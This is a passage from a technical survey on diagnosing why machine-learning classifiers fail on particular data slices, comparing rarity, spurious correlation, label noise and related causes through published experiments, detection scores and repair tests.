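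The team could train models on 25, 50 and 100 nest photographs while leaving the other 9,900 photographs unchanged. It should repeat each step with different nests and average the results. If the error is still falling steeply between 50 and 100, more nest photographs will probably help.

The floor is much harder to estimate. With 100, 200 and 400 examples, the first group's errors are 13.0%, 10.1% and 8.0%. A curve with no floor, 0.65 × n^(−0.35), gives 13.0%, 10.2% and 8.0%. With 1,000 test photographs, the margin of error for these figures is about two points, so the team could not tell the two curves apart. But with 10,000 examples, the curve with a floor predicts an error of 4.0% and the curve without one predicts 2.6%. With a million examples, they predict 3.1% and 0.5%. Chen and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with simulated data whose true noise they knew.

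### Three experiments with group curves

The first experiment by Chen and colleagues used census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 38.8% of the high earners among men and 44.8% among women. Among people who earned $50,000 or less, it wrongly classified 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women as high earners. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in misses shrank by 40%. The fitted curves suggest that with unlimited data the gap in misses would be about 4 points, compared with 6 on the full dataset. The gap in false alarms would stay at about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would reduce only the gap in misses.

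Their estimates of the noise in these data show how unreliable such estimates can be. One method gave 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, while another gave 0.1–4.0% for men and 0.1–2.7% for women. The two methods' ranges don't overlap for either sex. A lower figure for women is unsurprising, because only about 10% of the women earned over $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be wrong about only that 10%.

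In the second experiment, a model used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%. Among patients with cancer, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and Chen and colleagues estimated that adding more patients would not reduce it. They recommend adding information such as laboratory results. If they are right, the errors in this slice occur because the notes don't contain enough information to predict the outcome, not because of rarity or bad labels.

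The third experiment gives the best evidence that scarcity caused a gap. It predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. When Chen and colleagues added reviews of women's books and held the number of reviews of men's books fixed, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The fitted error floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, but those values are hard to believe because they imply that, with enough data, a model could predict ratings to within about 0.03 stars from the text alone.

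### Telling a rare example from a mislabelled one

Learning curves describe groups, but to correct training labels a team has to find the individual examples that are mislabelled. A high loss isn't enough to identify them, because an unusual nest with the right label can have as high a loss as an ordinary bird with the wrong one. Researchers have therefore looked for differences in how a model learns the two kinds of example, usually by recording its predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

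*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses two measures for each training example. Confidence is the average probability that the model gives to the example's assigned label over all epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, confidence is 0.54 and variability is 0.30. If it goes from 0.05 to 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, confidence is 0.10 and variability is 0.05. The researchers called examples like the second, which are low on both measures, "hard-to-learn" and suspected that many of them were mislabelled.

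To test this, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model chooses one of two words to fill a blank. A simple classifier that used only confidence then perfectly separated the flipped examples from the rest. But this was an easy test, because they flipped only examples that the model had found easy to learn, and a flipped label on an easy sentence stands out far more than a questionable label on an odd one.

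They also ran the classifier on the original labels and rechecked samples by hand without seeing the labels or predictions. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. Flagged examples were therefore much more likely to have problems, but these results don't show that the classifier finds most of the problems. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 examples, which implies roughly 11,400 real problems among the flagged examples and 19,400 among the rest. In WinoGrande it flagged only 31 examples, while 13% of the rest would be more than 5,000. These estimates are rough because the samples were small, and the figure of 31 is hard to reconcile with the sample of 50 flagged examples that the researchers describe.

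D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, put rare and mislabelled examples into the same training set. They reasoned that extra information helps a model learn an unusual image but can't make a random label learnable. In their versions of the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and 60% were typical. They ranked the images by the probability the model gave to each image's label. Without any intervention, the ranks of atypical and mislabelled images increasingly overlapped during training and were indistinguishable by the end.

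The researchers then supplied the extra information by randomly flipping and cropping the images, a technique called data augmentation. This separated the two kinds of image, although they began to overlap again late in training as the network memorised wrong labels. The separation lasted when the researchers augmented only the least confident 20% of images in each epoch. They show the separation in plots of the ranks but don't report how many images a cut-off would classify correctly. One of their two definitions of "atypical" is also weak, because it covers randomly chosen images that appear once in a training set where typical images appear twice, and such images may look ordinary.

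### Forgetting as a signal

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split the training data in half. They trained a network on the first half until it classified every example as labelled, then continued training on the second half alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded its learning time (the epoch after which the network always classified it as labelled) and its forgetting time (the epoch in the second stage after which the network always misclassified it).

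The method works because the second half contains many ordinary birds with correct labels. Training on them shifts the network's answer for a similar, mislabelled bird back towards "bird", so the network soon forgets the wrong label. The second half contains nothing like a truly unusual bird, so the network's prediction for that bird changes little. Maini and colleagues proved that a simplified linear model forgets mislabelled examples first and rare ones much later, assuming that the second half contains neither.

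They changed 10% of the labels at random to test whether these times could identify the wrong ones. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a mislabelled example ranks as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one.

| Images | Learning time | Average accuracy during learning | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (a small part of ImageNet) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
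| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

In Maini and colleagues' figures, forgetting time doesn't beat the alternatives on every dataset, although they write that it does. On CIFAR-100, for example, average accuracy during learning does better. The combined score is the best or joint best on every dataset, which supports the more modest claim that forgetting adds information.

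In the experiment on rare examples, each of 20 broad classes in CIFAR-100 had five subclasses, with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time correlated closely with subclass size, while forgetting time hardly did. Among examples that the network learns late, those it forgets quickly are therefore probably mislabelled, and those it forgets slowly are more likely to be rare.

A network can also quickly forget correctly labelled images in correlation slices. When the researchers trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot earliest included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. The network relied on backgrounds, which conflicted with the labels in these images. A team that deleted quickly forgotten images as label errors would delete the conflicting cases it most needs.

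Consistent label errors are an even greater problem. If annotators marked 95% of distant birds as "no bird" in both halves, training on the second half would reinforce the mistake, and the network would be more likely to forget the few correct labels. The method also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The network forgets nothing if the rate is very low in the second stage and everything if it is very high.

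### How well such scores travel

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) is the most systematic comparison, testing 13 scoring methods on eight planted kinds of difficulty in more than 14,000 set-ups. Methods that track the model's confidence during training, including the one from *Dataset Cartography*, did best overall. Random label errors were much easier to detect than errors that depend on the image, such as labelling a car as a truck. Atypical images were also hard to detect. The methods usually performed worse as the share of difficult examples rose.

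These tests mostly introduced one kind of difficulty at a time and measured whether a method could separate difficult examples from easy ones. A method could therefore do well on both mislabelled and atypical images without being able to tell them apart. Seedat and colleagues say the methods can't identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains. They excluded second-split forgetting, the method designed most directly to distinguish kinds of difficulty, because it needs an extra dataset.

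More recent work confirms that a single score is rarely enough. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measures how much information each example contributes to a trained model, and finds high scores for both mislabelled and atypical images. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several classes. Entropy stayed high for a harmless mole mislabelled "melanoma", but it was similar for a correctly labelled mole that was hard to classify. The study therefore also tracks whether the model's prediction matches the label. The two usually disagree throughout training for mislabelled images, but agree in some epochs for difficult images with correct labels. If the model never learns a nest, its predictions would also disagree with the label throughout training, so this signal is weakest for the rarest cases.

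The results also depend on when a team measures them. *LiLAW* (2025) compares scores on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels wrong. A score based on the size of the prediction error had an AUC of 0.918 after three epochs but only 0.757 after ten, as the network began to fit the wrong labels. Another score, AUM, stayed above 0.96. It averages the gap between the model's output for the given label and its highest output for any other label. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) also warns that accurate detection depends on well-chosen training settings.

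One apparent example of confusion between hard and mislabelled images in *LiLAW* is probably a mistake. One of its own scores has an AUC of 0.977 but an average precision of only 0.31. *LiLAW* attributes this to the score also ranking difficult, correctly labelled images highly. With half the labels wrong, however, a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.5, and the worst possible ranking has about 0.31. No ranking with an AUC of 0.977 could do that badly. Someone probably reversed the order of the scores for one measure but not the other.

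### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

No score identifies the cause reliably, so the team can try a repair and see whether the slice improves. If the team has already corrected its test labels, the expected result depends on which of the three causes is responsible.

| Change to the training data | Too few examples | Reliance on an attribute | Consistently wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add new slice members with correct labels | Better | Better | Better |
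| Add more of everything, in the old proportions and labelled in the old way | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Remove aligned cases until the attribute no longer predicts the target | Little change | Better | Little change |
| Correct the slice's existing labels | No change | No change | Better |

Adding correctly labelled members of the slice is the most popular repair but the least informative about the cause, because it should help in all three cases. Each repair also needs a control. For example, if the team removes 3,000 aligned photographs, it should also train a model with 3,000 random photographs removed, in case the change in the dataset's size matters more than the change in its balance.

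Yu and colleagues included such a control when they tested whether the slices found by their search method could help guide data collection. On the celebrity portraits, the model did badly on blond men and on women without blond hair in vintage-looking photographs. They moved the portraits in these two slices from the validation set into the training set. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly chosen portraits. They did the same with CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the model judged whether a patient was ill. They retrained each model three times.

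| Training data | Portraits: average accuracy | Portraits: worst group | X-rays: average accuracy | X-rays: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 37.8% | 86.7% | 40.3% |
| With random images added | 95.3% | 42.4% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| With targeted images added | 95.4% | 59.8% | 88.7% | 70.1% |

Targeted portraits raised worst-group accuracy by 22 points and random ones by less than five, so the choice of images mattered. But the targeted portraits both increased the number of blond men and weakened the correlation between being a man and having dark hair, so the result can't show whether blond men were too rare or whether the model treated being a man as a sign of dark hair. To separate the two, the researchers could have added blond women along with the blond men to keep the proportions the same, or removed blond women without adding any men.

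The slices may explain little of the gain on the X-rays. The original model was right on 45.5% of ill patients but 91.0% of healthy ones, which suggests that it had learned to answer "healthy" too often. When Yang and colleagues trained models on the same collection in the ordinary way, worst-group accuracy was 41.7%, close to the 40.3% above. When they sampled ill and healthy patients equally often, worst-group accuracy rose to 74.3% without any new images.

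### What twenty algorithms could and couldn't repair

That result comes from a much larger comparison. Yang and colleagues tested 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Most of the algorithms try to improve performance on weak groups without new data, for example by giving rare classes more weight. The study grouped the datasets by the main skew in their training data. The algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy where an attribute was correlated with the label or where one class was rare. They helped little where an attribute was rare, and generally not at all where it never appeared in training.

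On Waterbirds, where the background correlates with bird type, the best algorithm raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0%, but no algorithm in the main results gained more than half a point on two datasets where the only skew was a rare attribute. The result for unseen attributes has exceptions, since one algorithm gained five points on such a dataset.

A further experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why. They divided each network into its final layer, which makes the decision, and the earlier layers, which turn the image or text into features. They then trained each part separately on balanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

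| Part trained on balanced data | Correlated attribute | Rare attribute | Rare class | Unseen attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

When an attribute was correlated with the label, the network had apparently already learned useful features but gave them too little weight, and adjusting the final layer was enough to correct that. When an attribute was rare, only better features helped, and balancing produced few of them. This fits the earlier nest example, in which counting the same nests repeatedly added no new ones.

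The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it appears in the table. Half of the datasets have more than one kind of skew. The portraits, for instance, have both a correlated attribute and a rare class. In the main comparison, the algorithms also had no information about attributes, so those that normally balance groups balanced the classes instead. Some of the apparent success against correlations may therefore come from reducing class imbalance.

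The comparison also shows that a repair test can mislead if the rule for stopping training changes. Teams often keep the version with the highest overall accuracy. On the portraits, that version's worst-group accuracy was 18.6 points below that of the best available version. Picking the version with the highest accuracy on its weaker class reduced the gap to 5.0 points. The difference of nearly 14 points is more than half of the gain Yu and colleagues got from targeted portraits, so a team must use the same stopping rule before and after a repair. It should also check for false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision, meaning that a smaller share of their predictions for some class were correct.

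### When the repair doesn't match the cause

One common repair gives high-loss examples more weight, on the assumption that they are rare or conflict with a shortcut. Another common repair deletes the same examples as probable label errors.

Suppose that 10,000 training photographs include 100 nests and 200 ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The model gets 60 of the nests wrong and disagrees with all 200 wrong labels, so the high-loss list has 260 photographs, 77% of them mislabelled. If the team counts each listed photograph twenty times, the nests' share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 8%, but the share of the wrong labels rises from 2% to 27%. If the team deletes the list instead, it removes every wrong label but also 60 of the 100 nests, leaving only the 40 that the model could already recognise.

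Results for two algorithms in the study by Yang and colleagues show that upweighting is risky in practice. JTT gives extra weight to training examples that a first model got wrong, and LfF gives it to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased model. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Data | Ordinary training | JTT | LfF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes | 80.4% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 41.7% | 60.4% | 13.7% |
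| Celebrity portraits | 57.6% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| Online comments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 42.2% |

Wrong labels are a plausible reason for the poor results in recognising toxic online comments, because people often disagree about which comments are toxic. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure label errors, so the algorithms may have failed for other reasons.

Swayamdipta and colleagues provide more direct evidence on deletion. They trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande. Keeping only the highest-confidence third, which the model found easiest, gave an accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 77.9% for the lowest-confidence third. On a separately collected test, the lowest-confidence third even did better than the full training set, with 87.2% against 86.0%. That third contained the examples most likely to have wrong labels, but also many that were far more useful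 for training than average.

Maini and colleagues compared the two signals by deleting training images from CIFAR-10. When some labels were wrong, deleting the images that the network forgot first improved test accuracy. When all the labels were right, deleting those images lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones. Deleting the images that the network learned last lowered accuracy more than random deletion, as one would expect if many of them were rare but useful. The experiment measured only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the rare subgroups lost.

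D'souza and colleagues built datasets that contain both rare and mislabelled images, so we can use them to see what happens when a repair treats the two alike. On one version of CIFAR-10, augmenting only the fifth of the images on which the model was least confident raised test accuracy from 60.7% to 83.1%, although many of those images had wrong labels. Augmenting every image raised it only to 67.7%. Targeted augmentation may have been less dangerous than upweighting because flips and crops make an image harder to memorise, while extra weight pushes the model harder to fit its label. On CIFAR-100, however, targeted augmentation did worse than general augmentation, reaching 48.8% compared with 54.3%.

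A fixed confidence threshold can work poorly when rare classes also have more label errors. *CARE* (2026) argues that it rejects too many valid examples from these classes, because models are generally less certain about them. The wrong labels that remain also have more influence there, since there are fewer correct ones to outweigh them. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that the field has yet to confront the problem of separating atypical examples from noise.

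It is safer to send the high-loss list for blind relabelling before changing any weights or deleting anything. In the example, experts would check only 260 of the 10,000 photographs. They would correct 200 labels and confirm 60 nests, and the team could use those 60 to decide what kinds of nest to photograph next.

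## Slices with several causes, or with none of the three

A photograph of a bird can show a rare kind, lack the usual sky and carry a wrong label at once. The best-studied overlap is in the Waterbirds dataset. Of its 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and only 56 show water birds on land. Those 56 are a correlation slice because they break the correlation between bird and background, and a rare slice because they make up 1.2% of the data. Land birds also far outnumber water birds, which is why Yang and colleagues list the dataset under three of their four types of skew. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network trained on Waterbirds at first classified every image as a land bird, so the common class acted as another shortcut.

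### Rare and correlated

A common experiment adds conflicting cases to the training data and measures the gain. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) raised their share from 10% to 40% on portraits and two kinds of medical scan, and worst-group accuracy rose. But each increase both added conflicting cases and weakened the correlation, so either change could have caused the gain.

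Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested the effects of group size and the clarity of a spurious attribute separately. They simulated 3,000 training examples, with both classes equally common and the attribute conflicting with the class in 300 examples. They then varied how clearly the attribute showed in the data while keeping the group sizes fixed. When the attribute was clear, models large enough to fit every training example did worse on the conflicting cases than small models. When it was noisy enough, the large models did better than the small ones, even with the same 300 conflicting examples. Making the groups equal in size also removed the large models' disadvantage, so the disadvantage required both a small conflicting group and a clear attribute.

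Their explanation is that training favours whichever solution leaves fewer examples to memorise. Suppose 300 of 3,000 bird photographs conflict with the sky, and the bird's outline is misleading in 20% of all photographs. A model that follows the sky has to memorise 300 exceptions, while one that follows the outline has to memorise 600, so training favours the sky. If 1,500 photographs conflicted with the sky, training would favour the outline. On this account, rarity and correlation don't simply add up, because the shortcut leaves little to memorise when few examples break it. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this explanation for a linear model.

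They also tried the comparison that best separates the causes, keeping the conflicting cases and removing aligned ones. On the celebrity portraits, they discarded images at random until every group had 1,387, the number of blond men, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Large networks trained on the full data, with each group given equal total weight, had worst-group errors above 60%. The blond men were therefore numerous enough to learn from. Discarding images also made blond and dark hair equally common, so some of the improvement may come from balancing the classes. Balancing can't explain the result on the simulated data, where the classes were balanced from the start and discarding examples still helped.

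According to *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), whether discarding data helps depends on how many extreme cases the data contain, because those cases determine the boundary between the classes. Discarding led to the best boundary for bell-shaped data and made no difference for data spread evenly over a range.

A correlation can also do harm when examples are not scarce. In *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, Wang and Wang (2024) analysed the best linear classifier for an entire training distribution, so their theory does not depend on the number of examples. In their example, the spurious attribute matched the label in 99.9% of the training data and half of the test data. Test accuracy was 82.7% when the attribute and the real evidence were equally easy to separate into two groups. It rose to 97.0% when the attribute was harder to separate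 and the real evidence was unchanged.

### Correlated and mislabelled

Random label errors can push a model towards a shortcut even when they are spread evenly over the data. Suppose the outline of a bird always gives the right answer, sky matches the true label in a share m of n photographs, and annotators flip labels at random at a rate η. A model that follows the outline has to memorise only the ηn flipped labels. A model that follows the sky has to memorise the aligned photographs with flipped labels and the conflicting ones with correct labels. The difference is

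n(1 − m)(1 − 2η).

With 1,000 photographs and m = 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

| Flip rate | Exceptions to the outline | Exceptions to the sky | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

As labels get noisier, the gap between how well the outline and the sky predict them shrinks. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) proved that a linear model with room to memorise prefers the shortcut once the shortcut's advantage in simplicity exceeds this gap multiplied by a constant that reflects the difficulty of memorising. In their simulation, an attribute matched 99% of the labels, and the model handled cases where the two conflicted almost perfectly until they added label noise. Its error then rose much more on those cases than on cases where the attribute and label agreed.

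Their results on photographs are harder to interpret. They flipped 10% of the training labels and measured worst-group accuracy after ordinary training. One version drew training data equally from the four groups, while the other drew it from two mixed batches without group labels.

| Data | Groups used in training | Correct labels | 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | No | 81.5% | 64.6% |
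| Waterbirds | Yes | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| Celebrity portraits | No | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| Celebrity portraits | Yes | 88.1% | 63.1% |

With correct labels, using the groups raised worst-group accuracy by 5 points on the birds and 16 on the portraits. With 10% of labels flipped, it gave no improvement. A likely reason is that balancing gives a small group's wrong labels extra weight along with its right ones. But we can't tell from worst-group accuracy alone whether the networks relied more on the background or just learned less. Algorithms that resist memorising wrong labels beat ordinary training on coloured digits but had no consistent advantage on photographs. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts do less damage in practice than in their theory, partly because networks already trained on a large collection need less further training and so memorise less. The theory and simulations give good reason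 to think that noise can increase reliance on an attribute, but the photographs don't show how often it does. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) still describes heavy label noise combined with a change of data source as an open problem.

Label errors that fall on one group can create a correlation where none existed. Jones and Glocker relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on these labels and tested them on correct ones. They did this for 11 pairings of a medical image dataset with a patient attribute (age, sex, race or skin type). They also used a separate network to measure how easily the group could be recognised from the image, with AUCs from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy when this AUC was below 0.9. Above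 0.9, accuracy on the mislabelled group fell, and it fell further the easier the group was to recognise.

The earlier formula for one-way mistakes explains the pattern. A model that can distinguish the mislabelled group learns to treat membership as a sign of health. If annotators miss 25% of the group's sick patients, the model should call a member sick only when the true probability exceeds 1/(2 × 0.75), or 67%. If it can't distinguish the group from another of equal size with correct labels, the miss rate averages about 12.5% across the two, and the threshold is 57%.

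### Rare and mislabelled

Unusual cases may get worse labels because fewer annotators cover them or because an automatic labeller has fewer examples of them to learn from. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical language model that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and has learned from far more English than Spanish, so patients with Spanish reports would get worse labels. Direct measurements of a link between rarity and label quality are scarce. In the bone X-rays, the most common subclass had the worst labels, so rarity and poor labelling don't always go together.

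Label errors affect rare groups more, even when annotators are equally careful everywhere. If someone flips 10% of the labels in Waterbirds at random, about 350 of the 3,498 land birds on land become "water birds", while about 50 of the 56 real water birds on land keep their label. An auditor who relabelled the roughly 400 land photographs now labelled "water bird" would find that 87% show land birds, and would diagnose a noisy-label slice. But the annotators made mistakes at the same rate as elsewhere, and most of this group's labels are wrong only because it has so few real members.

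### Features that are hard to see

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues included subtle features among their four suspected factors, and subtle hip fractures are the clearest candidate for this cause. The model detected 90.0% of the 38 subtle cases (95% interval about 76% to 96%), compared with 98.1% of all fractures. But the subtle cases were also rare, and nobody varied their number in training to separate the two effects. If subtlety is the main problem, more examples should soon stop helping, and radiologists who see only the same X-ray should miss some of the same fractures. In that case, sharper images or another kind of scan would help more than additional X-rays.

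Subtle evidence also makes the other causes worse. When Wang and Wang made the real evidence harder to separate without changing the misleading attribute, test accuracy fell from 82.7% to 52.8%, which is near chance. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) found a similar dependence with small networks and artificial data. The networks ignored the misleading attribute when the real evidence was easy to use, until about 99% of the training data contained the correlation. When the classes overlapped, so that no model could separate them perfectly, networks relied on the attribute more readily, especially if few examples broke the correlation. A collapsed-lung classifier that relies on chest drains may therefore fail partly because untreated collapsed lungs are faint.

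### Attributes that never appear in training

A rare slice has at least a few training examples, but some slices have none. If the team's photographs include no birds at night, the team has no examples to weight more heavily and no learning curve to extend. Yang and colleagues use the term "attribute generalisation" for the ability to handle such slices. In one of their datasets, NICO++, some combinations of object and setting have no training images, and a model trained in the ordinary way scored 35.0% on the worst group. On Living17, where the test images show subclasses missing from training, such a model scored 27.7%. The 20 algorithms they compared offered little help with this problem.

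A very rare subpopulation may be missing from a training set by chance, as in Feldman's model, so the line between rare and absent subpopulations is partly a matter of luck. It also depends on whether pretraining data counts, because a subpopulation absent from a team's own data may be present in the data used to pretrain its network. Yang and colleagues found that networks did consistently better on their worst groups when they were pretrained on larger and more varied image collections.

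Eyuboglu and colleagues' definition of a failing slice mostly excludes such failures because it assumes that the training and test data match. Users of a deployed model have no guarantee that the data it receives will match its training data.

### A target class that is rare

Class imbalance differs from a rare slice in that birds as a whole are scarce, not just one kind of bird. Suppose a blurred shape is four times as likely to appear in a photograph with a bird as in one without. If half of the training photographs show birds, a photograph with that shape has an 80% chance of showing a bird. If only one in ten training photographs shows a bird, the chance falls to 4/13, or 31%, and the model predicts "no bird".

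The errors differ from those of the three types. The model misses faint birds of every kind, in nests and in flight, and raises few false alarms. The remedy also differs. The team can lower the score needed to label a photograph "bird" from 50% to 10%, which cancels the effect of the imbalance in this example but can't fix reliance on sky. The lower threshold causes more false alarms, possibly many, since nine photographs in ten contain no bird.

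Whether the misses are a fault depends on how the model is used. If birds are just as uncommon where the team deploys it, "no bird" is the most accurate answer for the blurred shape, but it's the wrong answer if missing a bird does more harm than a false alarm.

### The way an image was made

Two X-rays of the same chest can differ in sharpness, noise and processing. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) looked for classifier failures linked to such differences. They split each image into patterns of different fineness, from broad shading to pixel-level grain, and measured the strength of each. They then grouped images with similar measurements, without using diagnoses or patient records.

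They trained their models on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on images from three other sources. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, the AUC on the NIH collection was 0.835. Groups based on age, sex or X-ray beam direction had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, but the worst group based on image profiles had an AUC of 0.645. Across the sources and diseases, AUC varied up to nearly twice as much among profile-based groups as among random groups of the same sizes and class mix, so the profiles contain information about where the models fail.

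The 0.645 needs more caution because it comes from a group made by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images. These images are alike only in being unusual, so the group isn't a slice in the ordinary sense, and Halimi and colleagues give no margin of error for it. Groups made this way scored lower than the rest in seven of nine tests and higher in the other two.

On new images from the hospital that supplied the training data, the unusual images did not stand out. That suggests unfamiliarity more than poor quality, since a blurred image should be hard to read at any hospital. If so, much of this failure comes from attributes that were rare or absent in training, and adding such images should repair it. Where the image has lost the evidence, only a new X-ray will help. A team could separate the two causes by adding the unusual images to training and measuring how much failure remains.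 Records of equipment and image quality would help. Li and colleagues, for example, checked photographs of the eye by camera, focus, illumination and visible flaws.

### What rival classifications include

The main alternatives divide these failures differently.

| What is wrong | Three slice types | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
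| Few examples of a subgroup | Rare slice | Low prevalence | Attribute imbalance | None |
| An attribute goes along with the label | Correlation slice | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Prevalence disparity |
| Labels are wrong or inconsistent | Noisy-label slice | Poor label quality | None | Annotation disparity |
| The evidence is faint or looks different | None | Subtle features | None | Presentation disparity |
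| One target class is rare | None | None | Class imbalance | None |
| An attribute never appears in training | None | None | Attribute generalisation | None |

Yang and colleagues cover the most kinds of skew in the mix of training data, and they can measure each one from counts. But a team that used only their list would never relabel anything. In the harbour example, where the model was right and the test labels were wrong, the team would try to fix the model instead of the labels.

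Jones and colleagues classify disparities by how the data came about. They use the same three mechanisms as the later primer by Jones and Glocker: a disease is more common in one group (prevalence), looks different there, perhaps because doctors refer patients later (presentation), or gets different labels (annotation). Neither work includes plain scarcity. The boundaries between the three aren't fixed. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) had earlier listed population shift, meaning a different mix of patients, in place of presentation.

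They also ask whether the model should use the correlation, a question the other lists leave out. Age predicts Alzheimer's disease, and a model that infers age from a brain scan will probably miss more young patients. A search for correlation slices would flag these patients, but forcing the model to ignore age would discard sound medical information. If the correlation between race and a skin diagnosis comes from unequal access to clinics, however, the model should not rely on it in a setting with equal access. Jones and colleagues show that legitimate and illegitimate versions of each disparity can produce identical data, so no test on the data alone can distinguish them. Distinguishing them also requires knowledge of how the hospital chose, scanned and labelled its patients.

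### Do the three types belong in one list?

One could object that the three types differ in kind. A team can count a slice's examples and measure its label errors before training any model, but a correlation harms the slice only if the model relies on the correlated attribute. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" for the pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of it.

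According to *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), differences in prevalence, presentation or annotation can each make an ordinarily trained classifier rely on group membership. In the experiment by Jones and Glocker, faulty labels led the model to rely on group membership, so the affected slice is both a noisy-label slice and a correlation slice.

The same data can also produce different failures in different models. On the full set of portraits, the smallest network that Sagawa and colleagues trained had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the large ones exceeded 60%. Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks relied less on the shortcut than smaller ones when the real evidence was complicated but sufficient, and more when it was insufficient. They conclude that such failures depend on the combination of dataset, model and training method.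 If so, inspecting the data alone cannot establish that a slice fails because of a correlation.

A working list of causes only has to tell a team what to check next. The team can relabel examples if it suspects label errors, test the model on edited images if it suspects a shortcut, and plot a learning curve if it suspects scarcity. These checks measure different things, so they stay useful when the causes overlap, provided that the team doesn't stop at the first positive result. A team that noticed only how few water birds appear on land might collect ten times as many photographs in the same proportions, which would leave the correlation as strong as before. Teams also need checks for causes that the list omits, such as moving the score threshold when a class is rare.

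The reply doesn't justify using the list to count causes, because a count has to assign each slice to one cause. In the digit experiment by Konforti and colleagues, the pairs of 1s that weren't red belong under both rarity and correlation. A benchmark that reports separate scores for rare and correlation slices has to assign these pairs to one type, and that choice affects both scores.
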